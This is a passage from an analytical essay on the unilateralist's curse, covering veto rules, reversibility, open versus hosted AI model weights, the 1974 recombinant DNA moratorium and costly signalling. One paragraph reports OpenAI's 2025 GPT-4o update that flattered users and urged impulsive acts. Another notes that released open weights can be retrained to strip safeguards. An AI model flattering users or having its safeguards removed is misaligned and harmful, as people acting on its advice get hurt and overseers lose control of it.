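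The suggestion is a sensible way to think about the problem, but it gives the decision back to the person the principle was meant to restrain. Ellsberg could easily have imagined an informed public that wanted the papers published, and an official who thought publication would endanger soldiers could just as easily have imagined one that agreed with him. Neither would have learned anything from the exercise. A real panel of outsiders, briefed in confidence, would make its own judgements, but if the officials who wanted secrecy appointed it, Ellsberg would have had good reason to doubt its verdict.

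Bargaining can restrain people without requiring them to agree on who gets a vote. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* describes one organisation that wants to start a movement for AI rights and another that wants to lobby Congress. Each thinks the other's campaign would interfere with its own, and both would rather pursue a patient technical approach than see the two campaigns run at once. They can agree on the technical approach without either accepting the other's judgement. But people who have no power to act have nothing to offer in such a bargain, so it gives them no more say than a vote among those who can act.

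### Groups that already hold power

Bostrom and colleagues treat this as a separate objection in the working paper, in a section called "Empowering powerful groups". They observe that the principle could be especially useful to groups that are already powerful and can undertake many kinds of initiative. If such groups coordinate better, the gap between them and everyone else may widen, and anyone who thinks that bad for the world has a reason to oppose the principle. The section's examples are the mafia cartel and Ellsberg.

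The 2016 article drops the section and the general point about differences in power. It uses Ellsberg to illustrate a different objection, that acting alone has often done good.

The omitted argument holds even if the mafia bosses apply the principle fairly among themselves. If they let the tallest boss decide whether the cartel should break up, it would still be more likely to survive than if any boss could end it by leaving. A rule can treat all the members of a group alike and still work against everyone outside it. The reply that the principle favours no particular authority addresses which member gets to decide, but the complaint is usually about who belongs to the group.

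Weak groups can also gain from the principle. A small protest movement may suffer badly if one member does something rash in its name, and *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* recommends restraint to campaigners for this reason. The principle strengthens whichever group manages to apply it, not only those in power, although the concern in the working paper was that powerful groups have more to gain.

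### The power to block

The same arithmetic applies if each of the fifteen can veto a step and does so on seeing a red light. As a group, they block almost 99% of good steps, let practically no harmful ones through, and are wrong 49% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution. Many vetoes presumably reflect national interests, but others may reflect honest disagreement about the common good, and governments at least defend their vetoes in those terms. The United States justified its 2011 veto of a resolution condemning Israeli settlements by arguing that the resolution would obstruct peace talks. If it believed this, the member most pessimistic about the resolution's value decided for everyone.

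*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* describes free unilateral action and required consensus as the two ends of a spectrum. In the example of the fifteen people and their lights, the group is wrong 46% of the time if a step goes ahead whenever any two of them favour it. Requiring four in favour reduces this to 27%, and requiring eight reduces it to 1.7%. Beyond eight, the error rate rises again, reaching 27% when twelve must agree and 49% when all fifteen must.

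Blocking a good step is often a much smaller mistake than allowing a harmful one, as someone who fears a catastrophe may argue. This favours a stricter rule than a simple majority, but rarely a veto. In this example, letting any one person block a step does better than a majority vote only if a harmful step does more than about 56 times as much harm as a good step does good. At that ratio, requiring ten of the fifteen to agree would lose only about a fifth as much as either rule.

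MacAskill (2022) called the blocking case the "bureaucrat's curse" in *Effective altruism and the current funding situation*. MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found the effective altruism movement, was writing about how it should spend a large increase in funding. He had seen something close to this curse. When someone asks for comments on a plan and one person objects strongly, he wrote, it feels irresponsible to go ahead, even when going ahead would be right.

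In his example nobody has a formal veto, but the person asking for opinions is conscientious enough to treat any objection as one. Someone who consults ten people before acting, and stops if any of them objects, is letting the most pessimistic judgement decide instead of the most optimistic. MacAskill's remedy is to follow the median view, with half the group more favourable and half less. A majority vote has much the same effect, which is why Bostrom and colleagues expect it to withstand a few extreme opinions.

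MacAskill also reported seeing people cite unilateralism as a reason against competition, as if every organisation in the movement should have a monopoly. He named no cases, and this is one insider's impression. But the argument he describes fits the model badly. In the model, a step has the same value whoever takes it, whereas the main reason to found a second organisation is usually that different people might do the work better. Competition also produces some of the independent judgements that make a median worth following, so a movement with one organisation in each field would have fewer opinions to consult on its next risky decision.

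His advice doesn't specify whose median view people should follow. He recommended consulting people inside and outside the movement who share its aims, and reported that its major funders communicate closely and coordinate. Close communication helps the funders pool what they know, but it may also mean that several of them effectively share one opinion, in which case the median of their views is no more reliable than any single view.

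LessWrong users have made the same point about censorship. A comment on Hornbein's post refers to an earlier argument that the "heckler's veto", which usually means preventing a speech by shouting the speaker down, is also subject to the curse. That argument concerned a board that reads posts before publication and may suppress those containing dangerous information. A board member who suppresses a post that the rest of the board thinks harmless is acting unilaterally, just like an author who publishes a post that everyone else thinks harmful.

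Suppose the board has five members, each of whom wrongly objects to 16% of harmless posts. If one objection is enough to suppress a post, the board suppresses 58% of harmless posts, which is also the share of harmful findings that get published when any of five laboratories can publish. If three objections are required, the board suppresses about 3%. Such boards can therefore be useful, provided no member can decide alone.

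A lone objector who can block a proposal therefore cannot fairly cite the curse only against the other side. The objector's veto matters only if nobody else would use theirs, so the objector should suppose that everyone else has looked at the proposal and approved it. If the objection rests on a general sense of danger, that supposition should usually be enough reason to withdraw it. If the objector knows something specific that the others have missed, such as a route from the finding to a weapon, that fact is the reason to stop, and the objector can share it with the others and let them vote.

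## Whether the curse covers acts that can be undone

The third reply is that the curse concerns only irreversible acts. Bostrom and colleagues mostly give examples of acts that are hard to reverse, but they expect a milder form of the problem even when people can undo an act. Undoing it takes effort, harm may occur before anyone notices, and people who disagree may keep reversing one another's work.

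### How much milder the problem becomes

Suppose each of the five laboratories could offer outsiders an online tool for designing viruses, and could later switch it off. A harmful step is again worth −1 if nobody intervenes, and the chance that at least one laboratory takes it is still 58%. If the harm were permanent, the expected loss would be 0.58. If the laboratory instead withdraws the tool after a tenth of the harm has occurred, and withdrawing it costs 0.05, the expected loss is

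0.58 × (0.10 + 0.05) ≈ 0.09

The mistake is just as likely as before, but it does much less harm. How much less depends on how quickly someone notices it. If 60% of the harm occurs before then, the expected loss is 0.38.

The size of the harm also matters. Suppose a reversible act would, if left alone, do twenty times as much damage as an irreversible one. Even if it is undone after a tenth of that damage, it has still done twice as much as the irreversible act. Some irreversible acts also do little harm. In one example from the 2016 article, a player tells the coach about a surprise party. Nobody can make the coach forget, but the harm to the team is small.

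The table shows how the rules already described perform on both kinds of step when half of all steps are worth +1 and half −1. Each figure is the average loss per decision, compared with people who always knew the true value.

| Rule | Harm is permanent | Harm stops after a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone acts on a positive estimate | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| The tallest director decides | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Each laboratory uses the best shared bar | 0.07 | 0.02 |
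| Majority vote | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nobody ever acts | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Letting the tallest director decide nearly halves the loss when harm is permanent. When someone can stop the harm, it doubles the loss, because the group loses more by missing good steps than it saves by preventing bad ones. A vote still reduces the loss in that case, but only by about a tenth as much as when harm is permanent, so a slow or expensive consultation may not be worth holding.

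The correction for the curse still applies when harm can be stopped. When harm is permanent, someone deciding alone should act if they are more than 50% confident that the step is good, while each of five people should require about 91%. When the harm stops after a tenth, the figures are 13% and 82%. The threshold for five people stays high because the other four are also more willing to act, so their inaction is stronger evidence against the step. But the expected loss from ignoring the correction is only about a ninth of what it is when harm is permanent.

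These figures assume that people undo a step only when it turns out badly. If any of the five can undo it on a private hunch, each of them can block it. A step worth +1 then survives only if all five think it good, which happens 42% of the time. Anyone who offers reassurance that a step is reversible, whether invoker or dissenter, should therefore say who would decide to reverse it and on what evidence.

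### Trials and option value

People can also learn from a reversible step, which may be a reason to act sooner. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a mathematical model of how companies adopt AI, compares full commitment with a pilot whose losses are limited. Suppose, for illustration, that a step is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. Committing to it permanently is worth nothing on average. A trial that reveals the step's value, and loses only 0.15 if that value is negative, is worth about 0.43 on average. If the possible values are +2 and −2 and a failed trial still loses 0.15, commitment is still worth nothing on average, while the trial is worth about 0.93. Greater uncertainty favours the trial because the company can keep the whole gain and avoid most of the loss.

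The model has only one decision-maker, so the curse doesn't arise in it. In a group, a trial also lets everyone see the same result, which is better evidence than five private guesses.

An irreversible step takes away the chance to use what people learn later. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (Schubert and Garfinkel, 2017) makes this argument to the effective altruism movement. It defines the *option value* of a choice as the expected value of having it available, and the *reversibility* of a decision as the inverse of the direct cost of going back. Someone with a white cloth can dye it black at any time but can't easily make it white again. The paper's examples of hard-to-reverse decisions for the movement are allying with a political party, growing large, and relaxing its standards of honesty.

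They also say the argument is weak in some cases. A permanent step may be worth taking if its expected benefit is large enough. Being able to undo a step is of no use to people who are already certain of its value or will never learn more about it, and it is worth less if the best opportunities are brief.

Schubert and Garfinkel also argue that a movement that repeatedly considers the same irreversible step will almost certainly take it eventually, provided the chance of doing so never falls below some fixed minimum. As with the laboratories, small chances accumulate, so a 2% chance each year becomes a 64% chance over fifty years. If the step is reversible, the movement also has repeated chances to undo it.

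Irreversibility and the curse are separate problems. Schubert and Garfinkel think the two problems compound each other when a few people can permanently damage a whole movement's reputation for honesty. But they doubt that one organisation could make the movement large if the rest resisted, so the choice to grow may be irreversible without involving the curse. If one member of a group vetoes an offer that remains open, the curse applies even though the group can accept the offer later.

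### Where institutions catch the mistake

Whether people can undo a mistake depends partly on whether anyone is looking for it. In Armstrong's malaria example, later tests catch bad drugs. He extended the example to courts, politics, markets and universities, which often get good results from people with partial or biased views. He also named three kinds of case where this protection is weak or missing.

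One is *tail risk*, a small chance of extreme harm. Armstrong's example is research that alters flu viruses, which might escape from a laboratory or help someone build a weapon. When critics challenged this work, the researchers relied on internal reviews, reviewers with similar priorities, and general arguments for pursuing knowledge. Armstrong saw no reason to think that these methods, which developed for ordinary research, were well suited to rare disasters.

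Being able to reverse an act is also little help in weakly regulated areas, where nobody may be in a position to insist on it. When companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, they could have stopped selling it at any time, but governments had little ability to detect or control pollution. The product's designers therefore had more reason to be careful, since nobody else was likely to catch a mistake.

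New technologies are the third, because governments seldom write good rules for them in advance. Armstrong thought this mattered more for large technology companies than for small ones. Regulators can usually deal with a small company's harmful product afterwards, but a product that millions of people already like may be politically impossible to remove, even if it does serious harm to others.

These conditions identify where mistakes are likely to last, which isn't always where the curse is strongest. If only one company could launch a product on that scale, it would have good reason to be careful, but not because of the curse.

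### Misusing the word "irreversible"

The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* (MichaelA, 2023) describes the common argument that people should not act now because the step is irreversible and they can always take it later. Both reasons can be misleading. Every act is irreversible in the sense that nobody can change the fact that it happened. The important question is how much of its effect would remain if people came to regret it.

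Suppose campaigners bring an issue to politicians' attention and later regret it. The politicians may lose interest once the campaign stops. Or they might have noticed the issue a few years later anyway, in which case the campaign changed only the timing. MichaelA expects this kind of fading to matter more than deliberate attempts to reverse the effect. Most acts fall somewhere between the white cloth and the surprise party, and calling them simply "irreversible" hides how much people could recover.

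Claims that damage to a reputation can't be undone need particular care. MichaelA's examples of steps that raise this concern include public discussion that might make a community look "wacky". Schubert and Garfinkel say only that a lost reputation for integrity is "plausibly" hard to restore, because a good reputation is easier to destroy than to build. They give no example of a movement that tried to recover its reputation and failed, and they accept that readers may disagree about how reversible their examples are. Someone who invokes the curse to tell a dissenter that a clumsy article would permanently damage a field is making a factual claim, and should know of comparable fields that never recovered.

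Holding back can be irreversible too. If the fifth laboratory withholds its finding during an outbreak, people may die whom vaccine designers could have saved had they received it sooner. MichaelA argues that delay usually loses some of the benefit and sometimes misses the only opportunity. Delay can be better than immediate action only if people expect to know more later or expect the action to become more valuable.

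In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD points out that both costs and benefits can be irreversible. Someone who buys a fishing fleet, for instance, can't easily put the money to another use. Analysts can allow for irreversibility and uncertainty together only where there is also a chance to learn more. Someone who invokes the curse to ask a dissenter to wait should therefore say what the group expects to learn and by when, since otherwise the request may amount to a permanent refusal.

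### Publishing AI models or keeping them on a server

An AI company can publish a model's *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download. Or it can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers use the model from there. Much of the difference between these options is in how reversible they are.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes many degrees of access, but treats the public release of weights as the critical boundary, after which users can copy, alter and redistribute the model without the developer's knowledge. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concludes that no one can then recall every copy or ensure that every copy receives safety updates. OpenAI also acknowledged in the *gpt-oss model card*, which accompanied its open-weight models, that after release attackers could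 retrain the models to remove their safeguards, and that OpenAI could neither add protections nor revoke access.

By contrast, OpenAI could withdraw a faulty update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model it ran on its own servers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it was clear that the model flattered users and sometimes encouraged their anger or urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

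The withdrawal limited the harm, but couldn't undo whatever had already happened to users who acted on bad advice that weekend. A trial justifies a lower bar only if it measures what might go wrong. OpenAI's trial before the release had missed the fault because the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it, and the company released it even though some expert testers had thought the model "felt" slightly off.

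A later case shows that withdrawals are also reversible. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company would disable both models for all customers. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company had no reliable way to check nationality immediately. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, as Sobhan (2026) also reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

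The government had acted on a report that users could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same software flaws. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*, about a hundred cybersecurity leaders signed a letter complaining that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. If the government was wrong, defenders lost the use of the models for nearly three weeks, not permanently. If Anthropic had published the weights, the government could have stopped further downloads from the company, but not the use of existing copies.

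A service can have permanent effects even if it can be switched off, which makes the contrast less sharp. Solaiman (2025), in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, notes that a model with public weights may be too difficult or expensive for many people to run, while a simple website can put a closed model in the hands of millions, including criminals. Other developers can also copy a service's capabilities. The Next Web reported that the White House had accused the Chinese company Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model by *distillation*, or training one model on another's output, in this case that of Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, so if the accusation is correct, Fable helped create a model that nobody can withdraw, even though Anthropic could switch off Fable itself.

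Faults in closed models may also go unnoticed for longer. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) quotes a letter in which companies defending open weights warn that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. *International AI Safety Report* also says that open weights make flaws easier for researchers to find. Publishing weights may therefore help people notice a problem sooner but leave no one able to remove it from every copy.

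The permanence of a release also does not show how much harm it adds. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, experts broadly agree that the relevant measure is *marginal risk*, the change in risk compared with existing models and other technologies. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American models. Once its weights were public, another developer's release of a similar model would probably add much less risk than the first. But if several developers in turn release slightly more capable models, each can truthfully say that it added little risk, and nobody can reverse the combined increase.

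Before the irreversible step of releasing a model's weights, a developer can learn more by offering the model as a service or, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019, by publishing smaller versions. Because weight releases are permanent, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly calls for testing each model and comparing the costs and benefits of release, and it opposes any commitment to publish regardless of risk. Its example of a model whose weights no one should release is one with expert knowledge of viruses, which could help a non-expert build a biological weapon.

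### The account an invoker owes

A weaker form of the third reply is defensible. The case for deferring to the group is stronger when an act could do more harm that nobody could undo, and anyone who invokes the curse on those grounds has to describe that harm. The models support Hornbein's demand for specific harms on this point, because how bad it is to act too readily depends on how much damage would remain after someone intervened.

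Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave an account of this kind in a July 2026 Anthropic post. He feared that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defences would take years to build. Since nobody can withdraw published weights, attackers would keep that advantage. He opposed a general ban on open weights and wanted developers to test all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. He offered his prediction about attackers and defenders as a possibility, and it may be wrong. But critics can dispute the mechanism or point to test results, which they could not do if he had said only that publication was irreversible.

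The four cautious laboratories could likewise tell the fifth that its finding supplies a step missing from the published literature, that a vaccine is two years away, and that they would support publication once the vaccine was ready. The fifth could then show that a journal had already published the step, or that the vaccine designers couldn't finish their work without it.

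## Whether those urging restraint accept its costs

Someone who invokes the unilateralist's curse can describe a specific harm, count the people able to act, and still ask others to make a sacrifice while giving up nothing themselves. To apply the cost-sharing test, a dissenter finds out what the invoker gives up under the restraint they urge. The answer affects whether the request is fair and is also evidence of the invoker's motives.

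### A vote without a commitment

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the problem of fairness with five nations, each able to carry out a project to cool the planet. Four agree to hold a majority vote and abide by it. The fifth wants to vote too, but will go ahead with the project whatever the result. Anyone who defers to a vote gives up some freedom to decide alone. The fifth nation would influence how the others use their freedom while keeping all of its own, so the four may be justified in refusing it a vote. Refusing would also encourage nations to commit, since any nation that wanted a vote would first have to agree to abide by the result.

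Suppose the project is harmful and each of the five nations has a 16% chance of mistaking it for a good one, as the laboratories did. If all five abide by a majority vote, the project goes ahead about 3% of the time. If four abide but one would ignore a defeat, it goes ahead about 17% of the time, slightly worse than letting a single nation decide for everyone.

Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether the fifth nation should lose its vote. Ignoring its opinion would make the group's judgement worse, because four judges who settle ties with a coin toss are wrong about 7% of the time, compared with 3% for five judges. The other four nations can avoid this by listening to the fifth nation's evidence without giving it a vote. The fifth nation then loses only its claim that others should defer to it.

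Someone who invokes the curse may not accept the restraint they urge on others. Suppose one of the four cautious laboratories urges the fifth to withhold its finding while preparing to publish its own version. Fairness no longer requires the fifth laboratory to comply, but that laboratory should still consider anything the other knows about the danger.

### What a sacrifice reveals

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence considered how an employer could identify able workers when every applicant claims to be one. A qualification can distinguish them, even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that less able workers find it harder to earn. Economists call such a qualification a *costly signal*, and these signals work only if they are harder for pretenders to send than for honest people.

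A claim is *cheap talk* if the speaker gives up nothing by making it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that a listener can learn a good deal from such claims when the two want nearly the same thing. As their interests diverge, the listener learns less, and beyond a certain point learns nothing.

In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, everyone wants the same outcome, so one laboratory could accept another's warning as sincere. When a dissenter doubts that assumption, it is useful to check whether those urging restraint would give up their own version of the experiment. Someone who thinks the experiment is dangerous loses little by doing so, because they wouldn't want to run it anyway, but someone who thinks it is safe and only wants rivals to stop would be giving up something valuable.

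Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of principled invokers and 20% of gatekeepers make a sacrifice for the restraint they urge, and that a dissenter initially thinks an invoker is equally likely to be either. Out of 100 of each, 60 principled invokers and 20 gatekeepers make a sacrifice, so an invoker who makes one has a 75% chance of being principled. The other 40 principled invokers and 80 gatekeepers make none, so an invoker who makes none has a 33% chance of being principled. The absence of a sacrifice is weaker evidence than its presence, because many principled people never make one. A dissenter who was initially 80% confident that the invoker was principled would still be 67% confident after seeing no sacrifice.

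It also matters why an invoker gives nothing up. Suppose that two thirds of each kind of invoker have something to give up. If 90% of the principled ones in that group give it up, compared with 30% of the gatekeepers, the overall rates are still 60% and 20%. But the dissenter can draw finer conclusions by separating invokers who refused to give something up from those who had nothing to give up.

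| What the dissenter learns | Chance that the invoker is principled |
|---|---|
| The invoker bears a cost | 75% |
| The invoker bears no cost, for unknown reasons | 33% |
| The invoker had something to give up and kept it | 12.5% |
| The invoker had nothing to give up | 50% |

In this example, refusing to share the cost is therefore quite strong evidence of gatekeeping, but having no cost to share isn't evidence either way. A dissenter should find out whether whoever invoked the curse had anything to give up before accusing them of gatekeeping.

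### The scientists who stopped their own experiments

The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research is the best-known case of people who accepted the restraint they asked of others.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, hoped to copy the virus's genes in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, heard about the plan and telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other scientists and decided that autumn to postpone putting the hybrid DNA into bacteria (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

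Because of this restraint, Berg's group lost the credit for being first to clone a gene. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), Mertz found a much easier way to join DNA in 1972 and used it to make molecules that could have let her clone a gene before anyone else. She destroyed them because of the possible danger. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer then used her method on non-viral material, and in 1973 they worked with John Morrow, another of Berg's students, to copy frog genes in bacteria. Berg didn't know about the experiment until it was finished.

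In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and eight other scientists published a public appeal, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists throughout the world to "join" them in deferring two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new forms of antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They acknowledged that they were acting on potential danger, with little experimental evidence, and that the pause would delay or even end some worthwhile research. They asked for it to last only until scientists had assessed the hazards or found ways to contain them, and proposed an international meeting early the following year.

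Several of the signatories had something to lose. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) reports that David Baltimore set aside his own polio studies. Cohen, who also signed, studied the DNA that carries antibiotic resistance between bacteria, so the pause covered work close to his own. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium.

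Berg's decision to hold back in 1971 is stronger evidence of sincerity than his signing of the moratorium in 1974. In 1971 other scientists remained free to overtake him, and some did. The moratorium stopped his competitors too, so each signatory lost less ground by taking part. This made restraint easier to accept, but it also made a signature less informative about the signatory's sincerity. James Watson signed, and by the February 1975 conference he thought himself a "jackass" for having done so.

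Some signatories also stood to gain. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique on behalf of Cohen and Boyer. Yi quotes a letter from Stanford's licensing manager, who worried about how this would look while the university was telling other scientists to "go slow". The timing had an innocent explanation, since the deadline for applying was near. Cohen also said he would make no personal profit, and the pause did not obviously increase the patent's value. But Boyer was already considering using gene cloning to make insulin, and in 1976 he co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech.

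### Giving up the work but keeping the decision

The scientists' critics objected mainly to who had decided what to do about the experiments. According to Fredrickson, Berg chose the final list of about 150 people for the 1975 Asilomar conference, most of them molecular biologists. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control research, but did not. Baltimore opened the meeting by excluding military uses and the genetic engineering of humans from discussion. Alex Capron, one of the few lawyers there, told the scientists: "This group is not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments."

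*CRISPR Democracy*, an essay on gene editing in *Issues in Science and Technology*, quotes Senator Edward Kennedy's complaint that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." It adds that the people who wrote the recommendations had the most to gain from permissive rules, and that many American biomedical scientists used self-regulation to head off legislation. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that this approach may protect scientists' independence for a while but has eventually made the public distrust them.

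These criticisms show that the cost-sharing test is ambiguous about what must be given up. In the example of the five nations, the sacrifice is the freedom to decide alone. The scientists gave up experiments for a time but largely kept control over when to resume them. Other researchers couldn't reasonably complain that Berg was asking more of them than of himself, but members of the public, who might have suffered if a dangerous organism escaped, could still complain that nobody had consulted them.

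The scientists did give up some control. They published their appeal, asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider appointing an advisory committee, and admitted sixteen reporters to the conference. Their rules also survived some outside scrutiny. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, set up a review board of residents, including a nun and an engineer, which heard more than a hundred hours of testimony. The city followed the board's recommendations and in effect made the NIH guidelines local law. Outsiders could reach much the same conclusion as the experts, but that doesn't make it fair that the experts reached it among themselves first.

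The restraint may eventually have benefited the people who accepted it. Scheffler (2025) argues that the events surrounding Asilomar helped make the commercial biotechnology industry possible and did not hinder research. The sacrifice can still be sincere, because a dissenter should judge it by what the invoker expected to lose at the time. A scientist who paused an experiment in 1974 could hardly have counted on a new industry to make up for the loss.

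### Baptists and bootleggers

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle described how people with very different motives can support the same restriction. Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, made a respectable public argument for laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited from those laws because their legal competitors had to close for the day.

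The cost-sharing test works badly here. Baptists who never drink give up nothing when the shops close, so they fail it despite being sincere. Asking what each supporter gains is more helpful, since the bootleggers profit from the restriction and the Baptists don't. But the bootleggers' profits don't show that the law is bad, because any effect Sunday closing has on violence doesn't depend on who lobbied for it.

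One person can also have both kinds of motive, or appear to. Fredrickson describes how Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, had some unusual hybrid viruses in 1971 that other laboratories wanted. Watson, who directed one of those laboratories, complained that Lewis hadn't shared them and listed ways to force him to. Lewis replied that the viruses might be dangerous and he was reluctant to share them unless recipients acknowledged the hazards and took precautions. Watson had some reason to be suspicious, because keeping the viruses would have given Lewis an advantage over his competitors. But Lewis sent samples the next month and pressed the NIH to require anyone who received potentially hazardous viruses to agree to the same conditions. Someone who only wanted to protect his lead would have had little reason to do either.

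### Whether invokers follow their own rule

A dissenter can also check whether someone who invokes the curse applies the rule to their own projects. A person who accepts one particular restraint may still act alone elsewhere. They may also use a veto freely while warning others about the curse, even though it applies to a lone objector too.

Sempere, in *Unflattering aspects of Effective Altruism* (2024), accused the movement's leaders of this kind of inconsistency. He wrote that if he wanted to do something risky on his own, he had to beware of the curse and "build consensus". Meanwhile Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, gave $30 million to OpenAI and supported policy advocacy that he believes contributed to excessive American inflation in 2021. He suspected that people would call these decisions good judgement, or bets that had looked good at the time.

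Sempere doesn't say which leaders gave members this advice, or name a project it stopped. His essay is good evidence of how one disillusioned member saw the movement, but not of how often its leaders used the argument. He also doesn't show that Open Philanthropy made the OpenAI grant without consulting anyone.

A commenter replied that the charge misunderstood the curse, and offered two imaginary cases. In one, a thousand thoughtful people each have a button that would make all mosquitoes disappear, and each should consider what it means that nobody else has pressed it. In the other, only one person has such a button and can simply judge whether pressing it would do more good than harm.

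The commenter thought Open Philanthropy was close to being the only one able to act, because its main donor was one of the few billionaires, and perhaps the only one, who approached giving the way the movement does. By contrast, many people could start, for instance, an inflammatory campaign about AI, so a member considering one should take into account that nobody else has started one.

The commenter is right about the model, in which the correction is zero for someone who is the only one able to act. The correction would also be very small if the funder were nearly alone. With two people, the bar falls from 0.54 to about 0.07 if each thinks the chance that the other can act is only one in five. A funder can therefore make a large grant and warn members about the curse without contradicting itself.

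But this answers only part of the charge. Members also had to build consensus, and consultation helps even when nobody else can act, because several independent judges make fewer mistakes than one. If leaders wanted members to consult others because mistakes could be harmful, the same reason applied to a $30 million grant. Sempere estimates that Open Philanthropy directed about 90% of the movement's funding. If that is right, a member who needed money had to persuade Open Philanthropy, which could make grants without anyone else's agreement.

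The reply also doesn't cover Sempere's other example. Many organisations can lobby a government, so a funder that supports a risky policy campaign may well need to consider why others have held back. How much their restraint matters depends on whether they had the same opportunity and considered it.

Even where the reply succeeds, it gives more freedom to people with rare resources. A billionaire who alone can fund a project needs no correction, while a member whose project anyone could start needs a large one. Leaders who explain this difference are still applying a rule that restrains members more than the funder, though they are not being hypocritical. For the same reason, a member with a rare skill should face less correction than one whose plan hundreds of others could carry out.

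To check fairly whether the person invoking the curse is consistent, the dissenter should look for a case like their own, in which about as many people could have acted, the possible harm was about as large, and undoing it was about as hard. If the person invoking the curse went ahead alone in that case, they need to explain why the dissenter should hold back.

### Cheap sacrifices and free advice

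A powerful organisation may be able to join in the restraint without losing much. If a company with twenty projects and a start-up with only one both stop the same line of research, the company loses a twentieth of its work and the start-up loses all of it. If the pause also protects the company's lead over its rivals, the company may gain overall. Spence's condition then fails, because a gatekeeper can make the sacrifice as easily as a sincere person. If 60% of gatekeepers in the invented example made a sacrifice, the same share as principled invokers, a dissenter would learn nothing from seeing someone make one.

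An expert with nothing at stake may still give good advice. Pollack gave up little when he asked Berg to stop an experiment in 1971, because the experiment was Berg's. But he pointed to a specific danger, that a virus able to cause tumours in animals might spread through bacteria that live in people. Berg was indignant at first, but he could check this concern with other virologists without knowing anything about Pollack's motives. He would have been wrong to dismiss the warning because Pollack had little to lose.

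The test should also apply to people who urge action. Yi quotes Francis Black of Yale, who told an earlier meeting at Asilomar in 1973 that scientists trying to control cancer should accept some risk. Even five or ten deaths, he said, might be a small loss compared with the lives saved. At the same meeting, Berg warned against gambling with the welfare of people "who depend on our judgment for their own safety". A researcher who accepts a risk of infection in the laboratory shares that risk, but if the infection could spread to the neighbours, the researcher also imposes it on people who have not agreed to it.

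Even when an invoker's motives are clear, they are weak evidence of whether an act is harmful. If half of all proposals are harmful and a principled invoker judges as well as one of the laboratories, that person's objection raises the chance of harm to 84%. A gatekeeper would object whatever the merits, so their objection leaves the chance at 50%.

With the invented figures, the chance of harm is 67% after an objection from someone equally likely to be either kind. It rises to about 76% if the invoker bears a cost and falls to about 61% if not. Harm is more likely than not in all three cases. The fifth laboratory could learn much more by checking whether its finding would help someone make a weapon.

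## What experiments show about conformity and hearing dissent

A dissenter can apply the hearing test by finding out whether anyone will examine their information and whether it could change the decision. Deferring to a group improves a decision only if the group is better informed than the dissenter. The group may not be better informed if the others have never looked at something important that the dissenter knows.

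Suppose the four cautious laboratories each judged independently and each is right 84% of the time. Their objections put the odds at about 790 to 1 that publishing would do harm. If the fifth laboratory disagrees but has only an equally reliable opinion, the odds fall to 150 to 1, still too high to change the decision. But if it has also found that a journal printed the same method years ago, and this shifts the odds ten thousandfold towards publication, they now favour publishing by more than 60 to 1. A vote would be four to one against publication in both cases, because it records people's conclusions but not their reasons. Somebody has to look at the dissenter's reasons to meet the hearing test.

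A group can seriously consider a dissenter's argument and still reject it. For example, the other laboratories might check the old article, find that its method never worked, and go on objecting.

### Whether people allow for the curse unprompted

Appealing to the unilateralist's curse adds little if people already correct for it. Experiments on juries that must be unanimous to convict are a natural place to check whether they do.

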